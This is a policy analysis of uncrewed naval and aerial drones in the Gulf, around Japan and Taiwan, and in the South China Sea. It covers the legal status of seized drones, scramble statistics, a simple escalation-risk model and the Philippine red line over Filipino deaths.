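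The next day Iran published a video that it said showed a Saildrone on fire after the Guards attacked it. An American official replied that every Saildrone was accounted for and working (Barrett (2026), *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*). That denial is a reason for caution about a newer report, by Iranian state media on 5 December, that the Guards had captured an American surface drone in the strait (Press TV's *IRGC Navy says trapped and captured US sea drone* (2026)). A day later the Guards called it a Corsair-type vessel worth more than $1.5 million (Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026)).

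The most violent attempt came in mid-September, when American forces destroyed two small Iranian boats whose crews were trying to take a Saildrone, according to *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (Toropin, 2026). Iranian state media had reported the day before that two fishing boats had come under attack off the southern coast and that several fishermen were missing. These were probably the same boats, and if so, the United States probably killed people to keep a craft whose technology it has long described as commercially available and not sensitive.

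In 2022 the United States had sent ships to ask for the same kind of drone back. The war explains most of the difference, because by September 2026 the two countries were fighting for control of the strait, and either side might have fired on the other's boats anyway. But defending an uncrewed craft can still kill people on the other side.

### Ship, warship or equipment

American officials called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that no other state may stop, search or seize it. The claim depends on the legal status of uncrewed craft, which lawyers disagree about.

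Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, bear that state's marks, sail under the command of a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. A naval drone can easily meet the first two conditions, and an officer ashore could arguably command it. The crew requirement is the hardest to meet, because "crew" would have to include people at a distant console, and a glider on a preprogrammed route does not have even those.

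The United States has a stronger argument under another rule of the convention, which gives the same immunity to ships that a government operates only for non-commercial purposes. This rule protects survey ships such as the *Bowditch* and does not mention a crew, so the United States needs to show only that the glider was a ship. The convention does not define "ship", and sceptics can reasonably object that if a small instrument for measuring seawater counts as one, a drifting buoy might too.

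Instead of calling the glider a ship, American lawyers could also argue that it was equipment of an immune vessel, so taking it was like taking a lifeboat from the *Bowditch*. This argument works well for a glider whose mother ship is alongside, but less well for a Saildrone that has spent months alone at sea.

Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, considered several of these matters unsettled and expected the conduct of states to help settle them. They described the device China took as a wave glider, which floats on the surface, but the Pentagon described it as an underwater craft.

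Robinson worries that state practice is settling the matter the wrong way, since each seizure that meets a mild response makes the next one look more normal. The worry has some merit, but the fact that China and Iran returned the craft is evidence against it. Both defended their seizures, in the South China Sea and the Red Sea, on grounds of safety. Neither claimed a general right to take American government drones in international waters, and the United States protested each time, which preserves its legal position.

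### A lookout with nobody on board

The safety argument has a better basis in the COLREGs, the 1972 rules for preventing collisions. These apply to every vessel on the high seas and define a vessel as a craft that can serve as transportation on water. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and other means.

An article for the U.S. Naval Institute argues that American surface drones break the rule requiring vessels to keep a lookout. Seamanship manuals treat a lookout as a trained person on the ship, with cameras and microphones as aids. After two merchant ships collided in 2007, an English judge held that safe navigation still required a good visual lookout despite modern bridge electronics. The article also notes that satellite links drop out, so a remote operator cannot keep watch at all times.

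The article concedes that the rule does not specify where the lookout must be. The judges were also ruling, in one case in 1872, on crewed ships that could have posted a lookout and failed to. Their rulings offer little guidance on a drone with cameras on every side and an operator watching the pictures.

The unreliable link is the stronger objection, and greater autonomy might answer it. Schmitt and Goddard describe the *Sea Hunter*, a 40-metre American prototype that operates autonomously under human supervision and follows the rules of safe navigation. Such a craft could keep avoiding other ships after its link failed, while one that relied entirely on a remote pilot could not. Whether software can count as a lookout is still unsettled.

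The COLREGs also determine which vessel must give way. The article classifies most uncrewed vessels as power-driven, but a small surveillance craft moving under sail may count as a sailing vessel, and motor ships must usually keep clear of sailing vessels. The *Jamaran* may therefore have had a duty to keep clear of the Saildrones it removed.

Even if an uncrewed craft broke the lookout rule, that would not entitle another navy to take it. If an immune ship sails badly, other states can protest and claim compensation for damage. American law also allows people to sue the government over collisions with its vessels, and the lack of a lookout would count against the government in court. The safety argument justifies removing a craft only if it is adrift or broken down.

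Robinson thinks lawyers have neglected this last situation. A captain who comes across a drone behaving oddly cannot ask anyone on board whether something is wrong. He may honestly believe the drone is a hazard, or he may pretend to. Iranian officials suggested that the Saildrones' navigation systems had failed, and only the drones' operators could show otherwise.

If American lawyers insist that a drone is a vessel, they strengthen its claim to immunity but accept that it must keep a lookout. If they call it equipment, the lookout rule may not apply, but the drone looks more like a loose object that any passing ship may pick up.

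### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which took effect on 1 July. The code covers remotely controlled ships as well as autonomous ones, and a ship may fall under it even with some crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft.

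The code is voluntary for now. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation will gather experience with it, start developing a mandatory version in 2028 and adopt that version by July 2030. The binding rules would then take effect on 1 January 2032.

None of this directly protects a Saildrone, because the code applies to cargo ships under the convention on the safety of life at sea, which generally leaves out warships and cargo ships of less than 500 gross tons. But the code could help the American case by analogy, because it gives the master overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board. If a merchant captain can command from an office ashore, it is harder to argue that a naval officer cannot. Opposing lawyers could answer that the code was written for merchant ships and sets safety standards that a small surveillance drone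 may not meet.

### Protecting uncrewed craft

Robinson lists several ways to protect surface drones, including warships watching over groups of them and a reaction force that can reach any drone in trouble. Nearby ships helped the Americans recover the Saildrones in 2022. Guarding every drone this way would be expensive, since the Fifth Fleet alone wanted 100 available by the end of summer 2023. It would also put crews back in the danger that drones were meant to spare them. Rivals would be more reluctant to take a guarded drone, so seizures would probably become rarer. But each attempt would start with armed people facing each other, which can end in a sinking, as it did for the two boats in September 2026.

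A cheaper approach is to build craft that hold nothing worth stealing. Robinson reports that many in the Navy favour this for small drones, and it matches how the Pentagon and Anduril talked about the lost Dive-LD. It is the least escalatory choice because the owner can accept a loss. But accepting losses invites more seizures, and the captor still gains something. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy told Reuters that the captured vehicle could help the Guards improve their own designs, and that Iran would also use it as propaganda. The approach also doesn't work for drones that need classified sensors.

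For drones with secrets on board, Robinson suggests explosives that destroy the craft if someone seizes it. This is the most dangerous of the proposals. The charge could go off while the captors' sailors were hauling the drone on deck, killing people in a seizure that would otherwise have led to an exchange of protests. A floating bomb also endangers shipping, so captors who said they seized the drone to keep navigation safe would have a valid reason. Software that erases the data when someone opens the drone would protect the secrets without harming anyone, although it would not save the hardware.

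Larger vessels could carry a security team or a skeleton crew, which would also solve the lookout problem. But a rival could then capture or kill those people, and a small team on a big ship might tempt it to try. The Navy is reluctant to do this, and the admiral who ran its uncrewed ship programme said he did not want crews to become a "crutch".

The preferred solution in the Naval Institute article is new international rules. These could require uncrewed vessels to carry 360-degree infrared cameras and microphones that pick up ships' sound signals, and could set out how crewed and uncrewed vessels should avoid each other. A hostile captain would then have less excuse to call a drone a hazard if it met the standard. The rules would not stop a government willing to lie, but they would make the lie easier to expose.

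Full recognition of drones as warships might deter rivals from seizing them, because taking one would openly violate a warship's immunity. If a rival took one anyway, the owner would find it harder to let the matter go after publicly declaring the drone a warship like any other. The United States treated the seizures of 2016 and 2022 as theft of property, which left it free to settle for getting the property back. Chinese and Iranian drones would gain the same status, so American commanders would have less freedom to remove one that was loitering near their ships.

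## Chinese drone flights around Japan and Taiwan

A count of uneventful flights would show whether drones have made harassment more frequent. Japan and Taiwan come closest to publishing one. Japan reports how often it sends up fighters to meet approaching aircraft, and Taiwan reports how many Chinese military aircraft it detects each day.

The drones are large fixed-wing aircraft. Japan's defence ministry has identified six Chinese types, according to The Diplomat's *Japanese Fighter Jets Scrambled 30 Times Against Chinese Military Drones in FY2024* (2025). They include the TB-001 and GJ-2, which can carry weapons, and the BZK-005 and WZ-7, which do reconnaissance. Ground crews operate such aircraft over radio or satellite links, though the drones can also fly a preset route. China does not disclose how it controlled any particular flight, and nothing in the Japanese or Taiwanese data suggests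 that a drone chose its own course.

### Four scrambles, then thirty

When foreign military aircraft approach Japan, its air force can launch fighters at short notice to identify and follow them. The government counts these launches, known as scrambles, by fiscal year (April to March). The Diplomat (2023) reported four scrambles against Chinese drones in fiscal 2021 and eight in fiscal 2022. AFP's *Japan jets scrambled at Chinese drones up threefold on-year* (2025) reported nine in fiscal 2023 and 30 in fiscal 2024. According to Takahashi's *Japanese Fighter Jets Scrambled 704 Times in FY2024* (2025), Japan had encountered only 26 Chinese drones before fiscal 2024, the first near the disputed Senkaku Islands in September 2013. Subtracting the 21 from fiscal 2021 to 2023 leaves about five for the previous eight years.

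Japan published no drone total for fiscal 2025. The closest figure comes from the Japanese Joint Staff's annual report, which lists notable flights by 20 Chinese or presumed Chinese drones on 16 dates. The total was probably higher, because the list covers only flights that the Joint Staff chose to publicise. The list also counts drones rather than scrambles, and the same fighters may have met two drones on one day. It is therefore unclear whether drone scrambles rose or fell that year.

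Japan's scrambles against all Chinese aircraft fell by half over the same five years, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Scrambles, all Chinese aircraft | Scrambles, Chinese drones | Drone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 722 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 575 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 479 | 9 | 1.9% |
| 2024 | 464 | 30 | 6.5% |
| 2025 | 366 | no total (20 drones listed) | about 5% |

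The number of scrambles has fallen and the share involving drones has grown, but crewed aircraft still accounted for 434 of the 464 scrambles in fiscal 2024.

Japan's scrambles against Chinese aircraft have since risen again, to 285 between April and September 2026 from 198 a year earlier. The Joint Staff named Y-9 intelligence planes and joint flights by Chinese and Russian bombers, all of them crewed, as the main Chinese activity of those six months. September had the most scrambles against Chinese aircraft, 70, and Japan reported Y-9s on five days in a row that month. *被「這國」害到半年緊急升空攔截285次! 中無人機越來越猖狂 日戰機疲於奔命* (李, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, presents the rise as ever bolder drones wearing out Japan's fighter force, which the official figures don't support.

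Drones were missing from the published lists from 24 November 2025 until 12 June 2026, when a TB-001 flew down the East China Sea on much the same route as a Y-9. The Aviationist (2026) took a message from Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, to mean that this was the first TB-001 Japan had ever intercepted. Koizumi had written only that it was the first of the fiscal year, and Japan had publicised a TB-001 as recently as April 2025. Others followed on 18 August and 19 October.

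### Why scrambles undercount flights

The number of Japanese scrambles depends on Japan's policy as well as on how often Chinese aircraft fly nearby, and that policy has changed. Government sources told Kyodo News in 2021 that Japan now launched fighters only against Chinese aircraft that threatened to enter its airspace, and used radar stations and early-warning planes to watch the rest (The Jakarta Post, *Japan scrambling jets less against China as more F-35 deployment eyed*, 2021). The air force wanted to reduce the strain on its pilots and free time for training on its new F-35s. In the first nine months of fiscal 2020 it scrambled 331 times, 192 fewer than in the same months of the previous year, although China had not become less active.

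Despite the tighter rule, scrambles against Chinese aircraft rose from 458 in fiscal 2020 to 722 in fiscal 2021. The published figures don't show whether more Chinese aircraft were heading for Japanese airspace or commanders were applying the rule more loosely. Takahashi reports that in April 2025 General Yoshihide Yoshida, then chief of the Joint Staff, said Japan was again trying to scramble less "even if the same number of aircraft are flying in". Some of the fall from 722 to 366 is therefore due to Japan's choice to scramble less, but nobody outside the defence ministry can say how much.

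It is unclear whether this distorts the drone count more than the crewed one. A slow drone on a steady course gives radar operators plenty of time to see that it will stay outside Japanese airspace, so it should be among the first aircraft that Japan decides not to intercept. But Japan also has good reason to photograph unfamiliar types, and it identified the WL-10 and GJ-2 for the first time in fiscal 2024, according to its Ministry of Defense's *Report on JASDF fighters scramble* (2025). The jump from nine to 30 may partly reflect this interest in new types.

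Yoshida offered another explanation for the jump, which is that China had apparently finished trial flights and begun using its drones operationally. If he is right, the numbers rose when they did because the aircraft were ready. China may also have been drawn to drones because they put no crew at risk, but the rise would look the same whether or not it was.

### A route that only drones took

Drones seem to have replaced few of China's crewed flights. Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2024, scrambles against drones rose by 26, while scrambles against crewed Chinese aircraft fell by 284. Even if every additional drone flight had replaced a crewed one, drones would explain only about a tenth of the fall.

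Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, lies 110 kilometres from Taiwan. Of the 30 drones in fiscal 2024, 17 flew through the gap between the two islands, according to The Diplomat, and Japan had first confirmed a Chinese drone there only in fiscal 2023. The list for fiscal 2025 has another 17 drones in the gap but no crewed Chinese aircraft. The Y-9s, bombers and J-16 fighters that reached the Pacific from the East China Sea flew between Okinawa and Miyako, farther east.

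The drones appear to have added a route, at least among the flights that Japan publicised. Each coast has 12 nautical miles of territorial airspace, which leaves a corridor of about 66 kilometres between Taiwanese and Japanese air defences. A government might well hesitate to send a crew through it every few weeks. This is the best evidence in the Japanese data for the prediction that states will fly more, and in more sensitive places, when no crew is at risk, though it amounts to only a couple of dozen flights a year.

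Elsewhere the drones seem to work beside crewed aircraft. Japan confirmed a Chinese drone flying alone for the first time in the summer of 2022, according to Jiji Press' *緊急発進、上半期446回 中国活発、無人機単独も* (2022). The Joint Staff also listed a crewed Y-9 on six of the 16 dates with drone flights in fiscal 2025. In June and August 2026, TB-001 drones flew close to Y-9s, and their paths briefly overlapped. The Aviationist notes that American and Australian forces have shown that crewed planes can control drones from the air, but nobody has established that the Y-9 crews were doing so.

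### Taiwan's count

Taiwan's figures fell much faster than Japan's. Ho and Morris (2026), of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, counted 1,763 Chinese military sorties (flights by one aircraft) in the daily reports of Taiwan's defence ministry between 1 January and 19 August 2026, against 3,603 in the same period of 2025. Days with no aircraft rose from 12 to 43, and days with more than 50 fell from eight to none. By the end of October the total was 2,264, about half of the 4,569 a year earlier (Connell, 2026, *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*).

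The remaining sorties were no bolder than before. In both years, 71.3% of sorties crossed the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, or entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ). An ADIZ is airspace beyond a state's territory where it asks aircraft to identify themselves, so foreign aircraft can enter it without breaking international law.

Neither tally separates drones from crewed aircraft, so the drone share of these sorties is unknown. Chung's *Taiwan ramps up development of anti-drone systems as PLA security threats grow* describes one August week, probably in 2023, when at least eight long-range drones crossed the median line. One apparently joined an H-6K bomber over the western Pacific, and two others accompanied a Y-8 anti-submarine plane. Some drones therefore flew as part of crewed missions, but one week of flights cannot establish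 their share of sorties or a trend.

Total sorties halved, which is still evidence against the simplest version of the argument that drones mean more harassment. Sorties would have stayed level if drones had replaced crewed aircraft one for one, and risen if drones had flown in addition to them. China may have flown more drones within the smaller total, but something other than the risk to crews was determining how much it flew.

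Diplomacy seems to explain much of the change in the number of Chinese sorties. Taiwan detected 82 from 15 to 18 September 2026, when it was holding live-fire exercises and two New Zealand naval ships passed through the strait. It detected only 15 from 24 to 28 September, during and just after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Connell thinks the pattern fits a military that flies less while leaders are talking, but concedes that the timing is the only evidence. A drone off Taiwan during the visit would have annoyed the American hosts about as much as a fighter, and crew safety was not at stake in the choice to fly less.

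Meanwhile, harassment by crewed ships grew. Detections of Chinese government vessels other than warships rose from 183 to 457 over the same 231 days. Ho and Morris attribute most of the rise to the coast guard, which began patrolling east of Taiwan's main island in June. In October, a Chinese cutter sailed with its identification signal off into restricted waters around Dongsha, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, and a Taiwanese cutter faced it in a standoff for more than six hours. The ships have not made up for the missing aircraft, since the increase in detections is only about 15% as large as the fall in sorties. But if harassment were attractive because it can be done without a crew, one would expect the growth to be in drones.

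### What it costs to meet a drone

Neither China nor Japan publishes what its sorties in these encounters cost, but flying hours give a rough idea of the imbalance. The TB-001 can reportedly stay in the air for about 40 hours, while a fighter can stay up for only a few without refuelling. If two fighters could follow a drone for two hours before another pair had to take over, following it for 40 hours would take 40 fighter sorties.

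Japanese fighters identify and photograph an aircraft, and radar can do much of the tracking. Even so, each scramble uses engine life and pilot time that the air force would rather spend on training. It also risks a collision like the one over the Black Sea in 2023, except that the defender's pilot would be the one in danger.

Drones have not yet put much strain on Japan. It scrambled aircraft against them 30 times in fiscal 2024, about 4% of its total scrambles, which include those against Russian aircraft. The strain could become serious if China sent hundreds of drones a year, but Japan has already found the easiest response, which is not to scramble when a drone is clearly just passing.

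Japan's defence ministry plans to buy large numbers of interceptor drones as a cheaper way to shoot down drones than surface-to-air missiles, according to China Military's *Japan's defense ministry to request record-high budget for FY2027* (2026), which relays a Kyodo report. The ministry wants them so that Japan can keep fighting in a long war. They would be less useful in peacetime, because Japan has no right to shoot down a foreign aircraft that is only flying past. But they could remove one reason for a commander to hesitate over a drone that entered Japanese airspace, since an interceptor would not use up an expensive missile or put a pilot at risk.

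### When defenders may fire

Japanese pilots who find an intruder in Japan's airspace may order it to leave or to land. If it has a crew, they may fire only in self-defence or to avert an immediate danger. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Japan then announced that it strongly suspected Chinese surveillance balloons of having crossed its territory between 2019 and 2021. Less than two weeks after the shootdown, the Japanese government loosened the rule on firing for uncrewed aircraft. Its forces may now fire at a balloon or drone that enters Japanese airspace if they need to protect people and property on the ground or keep air routes safe.

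Japan's official policy rests on the reasoning that a state needs less justification to destroy an object than to kill someone. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's study drew the same distinction by instinct.

The Japanese rule has had little use because it applies only inside Japan's airspace, and the drones that pass Yonaguni stay in the international corridor. Japan has publicised 49 violations of its airspace since 1967. Only one involved a drone, a small one that flew over waters near the Senkaku Islands in May 2017, before the rule changed. Crewed aircraft have provoked Japan more. When a Russian Il-38 patrol plane entered Japanese airspace three times on one day in September 2024, Japanese fighters fired flares as a warning for the first time.

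Taiwan changed its rules after small drones embarrassed its soldiers. In August 2022, amid the tension that followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, civilian drones flew from the Chinese side over Taiwanese garrisons on the Kinmen islands, a few kilometres off the Chinese coast. One filmed soldiers throwing stones at it, and the video spread widely. China's foreign ministry dismissed the flights as Chinese drones flying over Chinese territory. On 1 September, Taiwanese soldiers on an islet near Kinmen shot down a drone after warnings failed. It was a remotely piloted craft of the kind hobbyists buy. Taiwan did not establish who was steering it, and China did not respond with force.

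A month later Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that the government had redefined a "first strike". Taiwan had long promised not to fire the first shot, and had understood this to mean Chinese artillery or missiles. Chiu said that because China was now using means such as drones, Taiwan would count an aircraft or ship entering its territorial airspace or waters as a first strike.

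Japan's rule therefore depends on whether anyone is on board, while Chiu's definition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft alike, although drones prompted it. Taiwan seems very unlikely to treat a hobby drone over an islet as the opening of a war, and the soldiers who shot one down treated it as a nuisance. The wording is dangerous because it leaves a commander to judge how seriously to take a military drone that loses its radio link and strays into Taiwan's territorial airspace. Most of the sorties that Taiwan counts do not come close to meeting the definition, because the ADIZ and the median line both lie outside that airspace.

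### How many drone flights equal one crewed flight

Simple probability can combine the two claims about drones, that they fly more often and that each flight is safer. Let *p* be the chance that a single encounter escalates, and *N* the number of encounters. The chance that one encounter does not escalate is 1 − *p*. If the encounters are independent, the chance that none escalates is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one escalation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

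Nobody knows the real value of *p* for either kind of aircraft. The figures in this table are invented, on the assumption that a drone encounter is one-tenth as likely to escalate as a crewed one.

| Encounters | Chance that each escalates | Chance of at least one escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with crewed aircraft | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 500 with drones | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 with drones | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
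| 2,000 with drones | 1 in 10,000 | 18% |

When *p* is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on *N* multiplied by *p*, so replacing crewed aircraft with drones reduces the risk as long as the number of encounters grows by a smaller factor than *p* falls. If each encounter becomes ten times safer, ten times as many encounters cancel the gain. A tenfold drop is optimistic, since the survey answers on shooting down and avenging aircraft implied a factor of only about 1.7 to 2.4. At 2.4, 240 drone encounters would carry about the same risk as the 100 crewed ones.

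The rule assumes that drones replace crewed aircraft. If China kept up its 100 crewed encounters and added 500 with drones, the chance of at least one escalation would rise from 9.5% to about 14%. Drone flights added to crewed ones increase the total risk even if each adds very little. To keep the risk at 9.5%, the 500 drone encounters would have to replace 50 crewed ones, or one for every ten.

This makes the Yonaguni route look slightly bad for stability, because the drones there seem to be in addition to crewed flights. The effect is small, however. On the invented figures, the 26 additional drone scrambles between fiscal 2021 and 2024 would have added as much risk as 2.6 crewed encounters, while crewed scrambles fell by 284. To cancel that fall, each drone encounter would have had to be about eleven times as dangerous as a crewed one, which nobody suggests. The number of Chinese crewed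 flights may not have fallen much if Japan simply stopped launching fighters to meet some of them, but fewer launches still meant fewer chances of a collision.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Encounters bunch together in periods of tension, as the September figures from Taiwan show, so they are not independent. In October 2026, almost half of the month's sorties fell on five days. Suppose that drone encounters are harmless in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth, a year of crisis, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of escalating. The average chance is still 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 encounters a year, the chance of at least one escalation is about 6% in a randomly chosen year, lower than the 9.5% in the table, but 63% in the crisis year. The average therefore overstates the danger in ordinary years and badly understates it in a crisis, when a government most needs an accurate estimate.

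Earlier encounters also affect later ones. The flights over Kinmen in August 2022 led Taiwan to shoot down one drone and then broaden its definition of a first strike, which has applied to every approaching aircraft since. A government that loses several drones may grow used to the losses, as the United States seems to have done over Yemen before 2025, so that the risk per flight, *p*, falls as the number of flights, *N*, grows. Or it may become less tolerant, as one team in Lin-Greenberg's wargames warned, so that *p* rises. Either way, multiplying a fixed *p* by a forecast number of flights cannot settle the total risk.

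Escalations also differ in severity. The formula gives a protest followed by a single shot the same weight as an exchange of missiles that kills dozens. Multiplying each *p* by the harm an escalation would do corrects for this. If escalation after a crewed encounter did five times as much harm on average, 100 crewed encounters would be equivalent to 5,000 drone encounters instead of 1,000. That correction favours drones only if drone incidents stay mild, and the one over Israel in 2018 did not.

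The encounters also differ too much to share one *p*. The most alarming ones Japan has recently reported involved crewed aircraft. In December 2025, J-15 fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier repeatedly illuminated Japanese F-15s with radar, which leaves a pilot guessing whether a missile will follow. Japan's 2026 defence white paper also lists unusually close approaches to Japanese planes in June and July 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Japan Sees 'Urgent' Need to Boost Military*. A table of scrambles counts the fighters Japan sent to meet those J-15s the same way as the fighters it sends to look at a drone passing Yonaguni.

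## The Philippine red line in the South China Sea

Governments rarely announce which losses would make them use force. In 2019 Trump decided only on the evening of the planned strikes that a lost drone did not justify killing Iranians. The Philippines has come closest to doing so. In 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. drew a red line at the killing of a Filipino, but he did not say what he would do if China sank a Philippine vessel with nobody on board.

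The dispute concerns waters west of the Philippines, within its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), where a coastal state has the rights to fish, oil and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China claims nearly all of the South China Sea, although an international tribunal ruled in 2016 that this claim had no legal basis. The two countries clash most often at two reefs. At Second Thomas Shoal, Philippine marines live on a rusting ship that their navy deliberately ran aground in 1999. Farther north, Chinese ships guard the fishing lagoon at Scarborough Shoal.

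### What Marcos said

On 31 May 2024, after Marcos gave the opening speech at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, a delegate asked him whether China would cross a red line if its water cannon killed a Filipino sailor, and what would make Manila invoke its defence treaty with the United States. According to the official transcript, *Question and Answer Session at the 21st IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024), Marcos said that the death of a serviceman would raise the level of response. If a "willful act" killed any Filipino citizen, that would be "very, very close to what we define as an act of war", and the Philippines would "respond accordingly". He said this was "almost certainly" a red line, and noted that Filipinos had been injured but not yet killed.

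The Philippine president's answer left him a good deal of room to decide whether and how to respond, because it covered only deliberate killings and did not specify a response. A Chinese military spokesman focused on intent, saying that a country that went to war over one accidental death would be "a belligerent country", according to BBC's *Philippine president warns China against 'acts of war'* (2024).

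Marcos also said he believed his treaty partners held the same standard. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, spoke at the conference hours later. He called the harassment of the Philippines dangerous and the American commitment "ironclad", but would not speculate about how the United States would react to such a death.

The two men had described the threshold differently before. In April Marcos credited Austin with saying very clearly that the treaty would apply if a foreign attack killed a Filipino serviceman, according to the South China Morning Post's *Philippines’ Marcos Jnr says any Filipino death due to ‘foreign power’*. But in the public remarks that the US Department of Defense (2024) reported that month, Austin spoke of an attack on Philippine armed forces, vessels or aircraft and did not mention deaths. He may have said more in private. The difference is decisive for a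 drone, because an attack can destroy one without killing anyone.

### What the treaty covers

In Article IV of the 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty, the United States and the Philippines each agree to act against the common danger, following their own constitutional processes, if the other suffers an armed attack in the Pacific. Under Article V, an armed attack includes one on either country's "armed forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1953).

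That wording left doubts about whether the treaty covered the South China Sea and coast guards, which handle much of the activity in gray-zone disputes. Austin and his Philippine counterpart, Carlito Galvez, addressed both doubts in May 2023 with *The United States and the Republic of the Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines*, which place the whole South China Sea within the treaty's reach and count both countries' coast guards as armed forces. The US Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2023) presented this as reaffirming an existing commitment, whereas FPRI's *America and the Philippines Update Defense Guidelines* (2023) called it a practical change in American policy. Both can be right, since an existing commitment carries more weight when it is explicit than when lawyers have to infer it.

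Both texts require an "armed attack", which the treaty does not define, as an analysis posted by Brewminate (2026) notes. Neither requires a death or says whether a vessel needs a crew. The treaty and Marcos's red line therefore each cover some things that the other does not.

| What happens | Marcos's red line | Treaty and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate act kills a sailor on a navy boat | Crossed | Covered if the act is an armed attack |
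| A deliberate act kills a fisherman on a private boat | Crossed | Neither text lists private boats |
| An accidental collision kills a coast guard sailor | Not crossed, as worded | Probably not covered |
| A Chinese cutter sinks an uncrewed navy boat | Not crossed | Covered if the boat is a public vessel and the sinking is an armed attack |

The fisherman is the awkward case for Washington, because Marcos has promised a response to a death that the treaty may not reach.

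### Water cannon, ramming and knives

China has built its campaign around crewed ships. By mid-2024 its coast guard, alongside fishing boats that Manila and its allies regard as a militia, had stepped up its use of water cannon and ramming against Philippine patrol and supply missions, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Navy Times' *Marcos sets red line with Beijing over South China Sea harassment* (2024) attributes China's use of its coast guard rather than its navy partly to the treaty, since this keeps each confrontation short of open conflict. Water cannon still injured seven Filipinos in March 2024, in two attacks on the same supply boat.

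The most violent clash happened at Second Thomas Shoal on 17 June 2024, 17 days after Marcos's speech. The Chinese coast guard, helped by the militia and the navy, surrounded and rammed a Philippine Navy inflatable boat, then boarded it and wrecked its equipment with knives and axes, according to *Shifting Tactics at Second Thomas Shoal*, an analysis by AMTI, a CSIS project that monitors Asian seas. A Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The head of the Philippine armed forces, General Romeo Brawner, called it "piracy" and demanded that China return the weapons its men had seized (Castro 2024). China's foreign ministry denied taking "direct measures" against the Filipinos.

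Philippine officials then disagreed for a week about what had happened. The coast guard said the sailor had lost his thumb in the collision and called it an accident (Ong, 2024). On 21 June Lucas Bersamin, the president's executive secretary, said the clash was "probably a misunderstanding or an accident" and that the government was not ready to classify it as an armed attack (JURIST, 2024). Three days later the defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, said it had been deliberate and called it "an aggressive and illegal use of force" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), but Manila still did not invoke its mutual defense treaty with the United States.

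Some of the confusion came from poor coordination. The armed forces and the defence department had run the mission without their usual coast guard escort, and the National Security Council took more than 12 hours to issue a statement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). But even if the sailor had bled to death, the same officials would still have had to decide whether the killing was wilful. Bersamin was already calling the clash an accident, which would have kept it below the red line, while under Teodoro's reading it would have crossed the line.

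Chinese crews have been in danger too. On 11 August 2025, a Chinese coast guard ship chasing a Philippine coast guard ship near Scarborough Shoal collided with a Chinese destroyer and crushed its own bow. China's coast guard did not mention the collision in its statement that day.

The pressure continued through 2026. In June, *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) described warships of the two navies facing each other, which is riskier than a meeting of coast guards. *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Chinese water cannon indirectly hit a Philippine fisheries vessel at the shoal on 23 July, and that Manila accused China of breaking the COLREGs. The next day the Philippines reported the third confrontation in a week, while Southeast Asian diplomats were finishing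 a meeting in Manila (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Philippines Says Ship Hit by Chinese Water Cannon at Disputed Reef*, 2026). In October Manila said that a Chinese fighter had repeatedly flown close to one of its patrol aircraft. *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (CNA, 2026) gives both governments' versions.

On 5 December a Chinese cutter fired its water cannon at the *Teresa Magbanua*, one of the largest Philippine coast guard ships, more than 100 nautical miles off the province of Ilocos Norte. The *Magbanua* had gone to stop and document a survey by a Chinese research ship. This was closer to the main Philippine islands than earlier confrontations over the reefs, according to ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026). Manila protested and the American ambassador condemned China's actions. China's coast guard said it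 had taken "necessary measures".

This harassment grew without drones, which weakens the claim that having crews on both sides restrains it. If fear of killing someone made governments avoid these encounters, there should have been fewer of them as the boats got closer and injuries accumulated. The presence of crews may have limited the choice of weapons instead. Chinese coast guards carrying blades boarded a navy boat but did not shoot. That fits a government trying to stay below the casualty threshold, but China also had little need of guns, because water cannon and ramming were enough to stop a small supply boat.

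Replacing crewed boats with drones can hardly start harassment where it is already routine, but it could remove whatever has kept the methods non-lethal. A cutter captain who would not fire a cannon at a boat with six sailors aboard might fire at an empty one.

### Uncrewed craft in these waters

The United States handed over four Tritons, the Philippine Navy's newest uncrewed craft, at Subic Bay on 22 June 2026, according to MarineLink's *US Supplies Autonomous Drones to Boost Philippine Maritime Surveillance* (2026). The Triton navigates by itself on the surface or underwater. It can patrol on the surface for up to 30 days on solar power, dive to 100 metres and stay under for ten days. The four cost about $13 million in total. Chavez (2026), in *Philippines deploys US-made Triton naval drones in its western waters*, reports that the navy will use them to guard undersea cables and watch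 for Chinese ships and militia boats.

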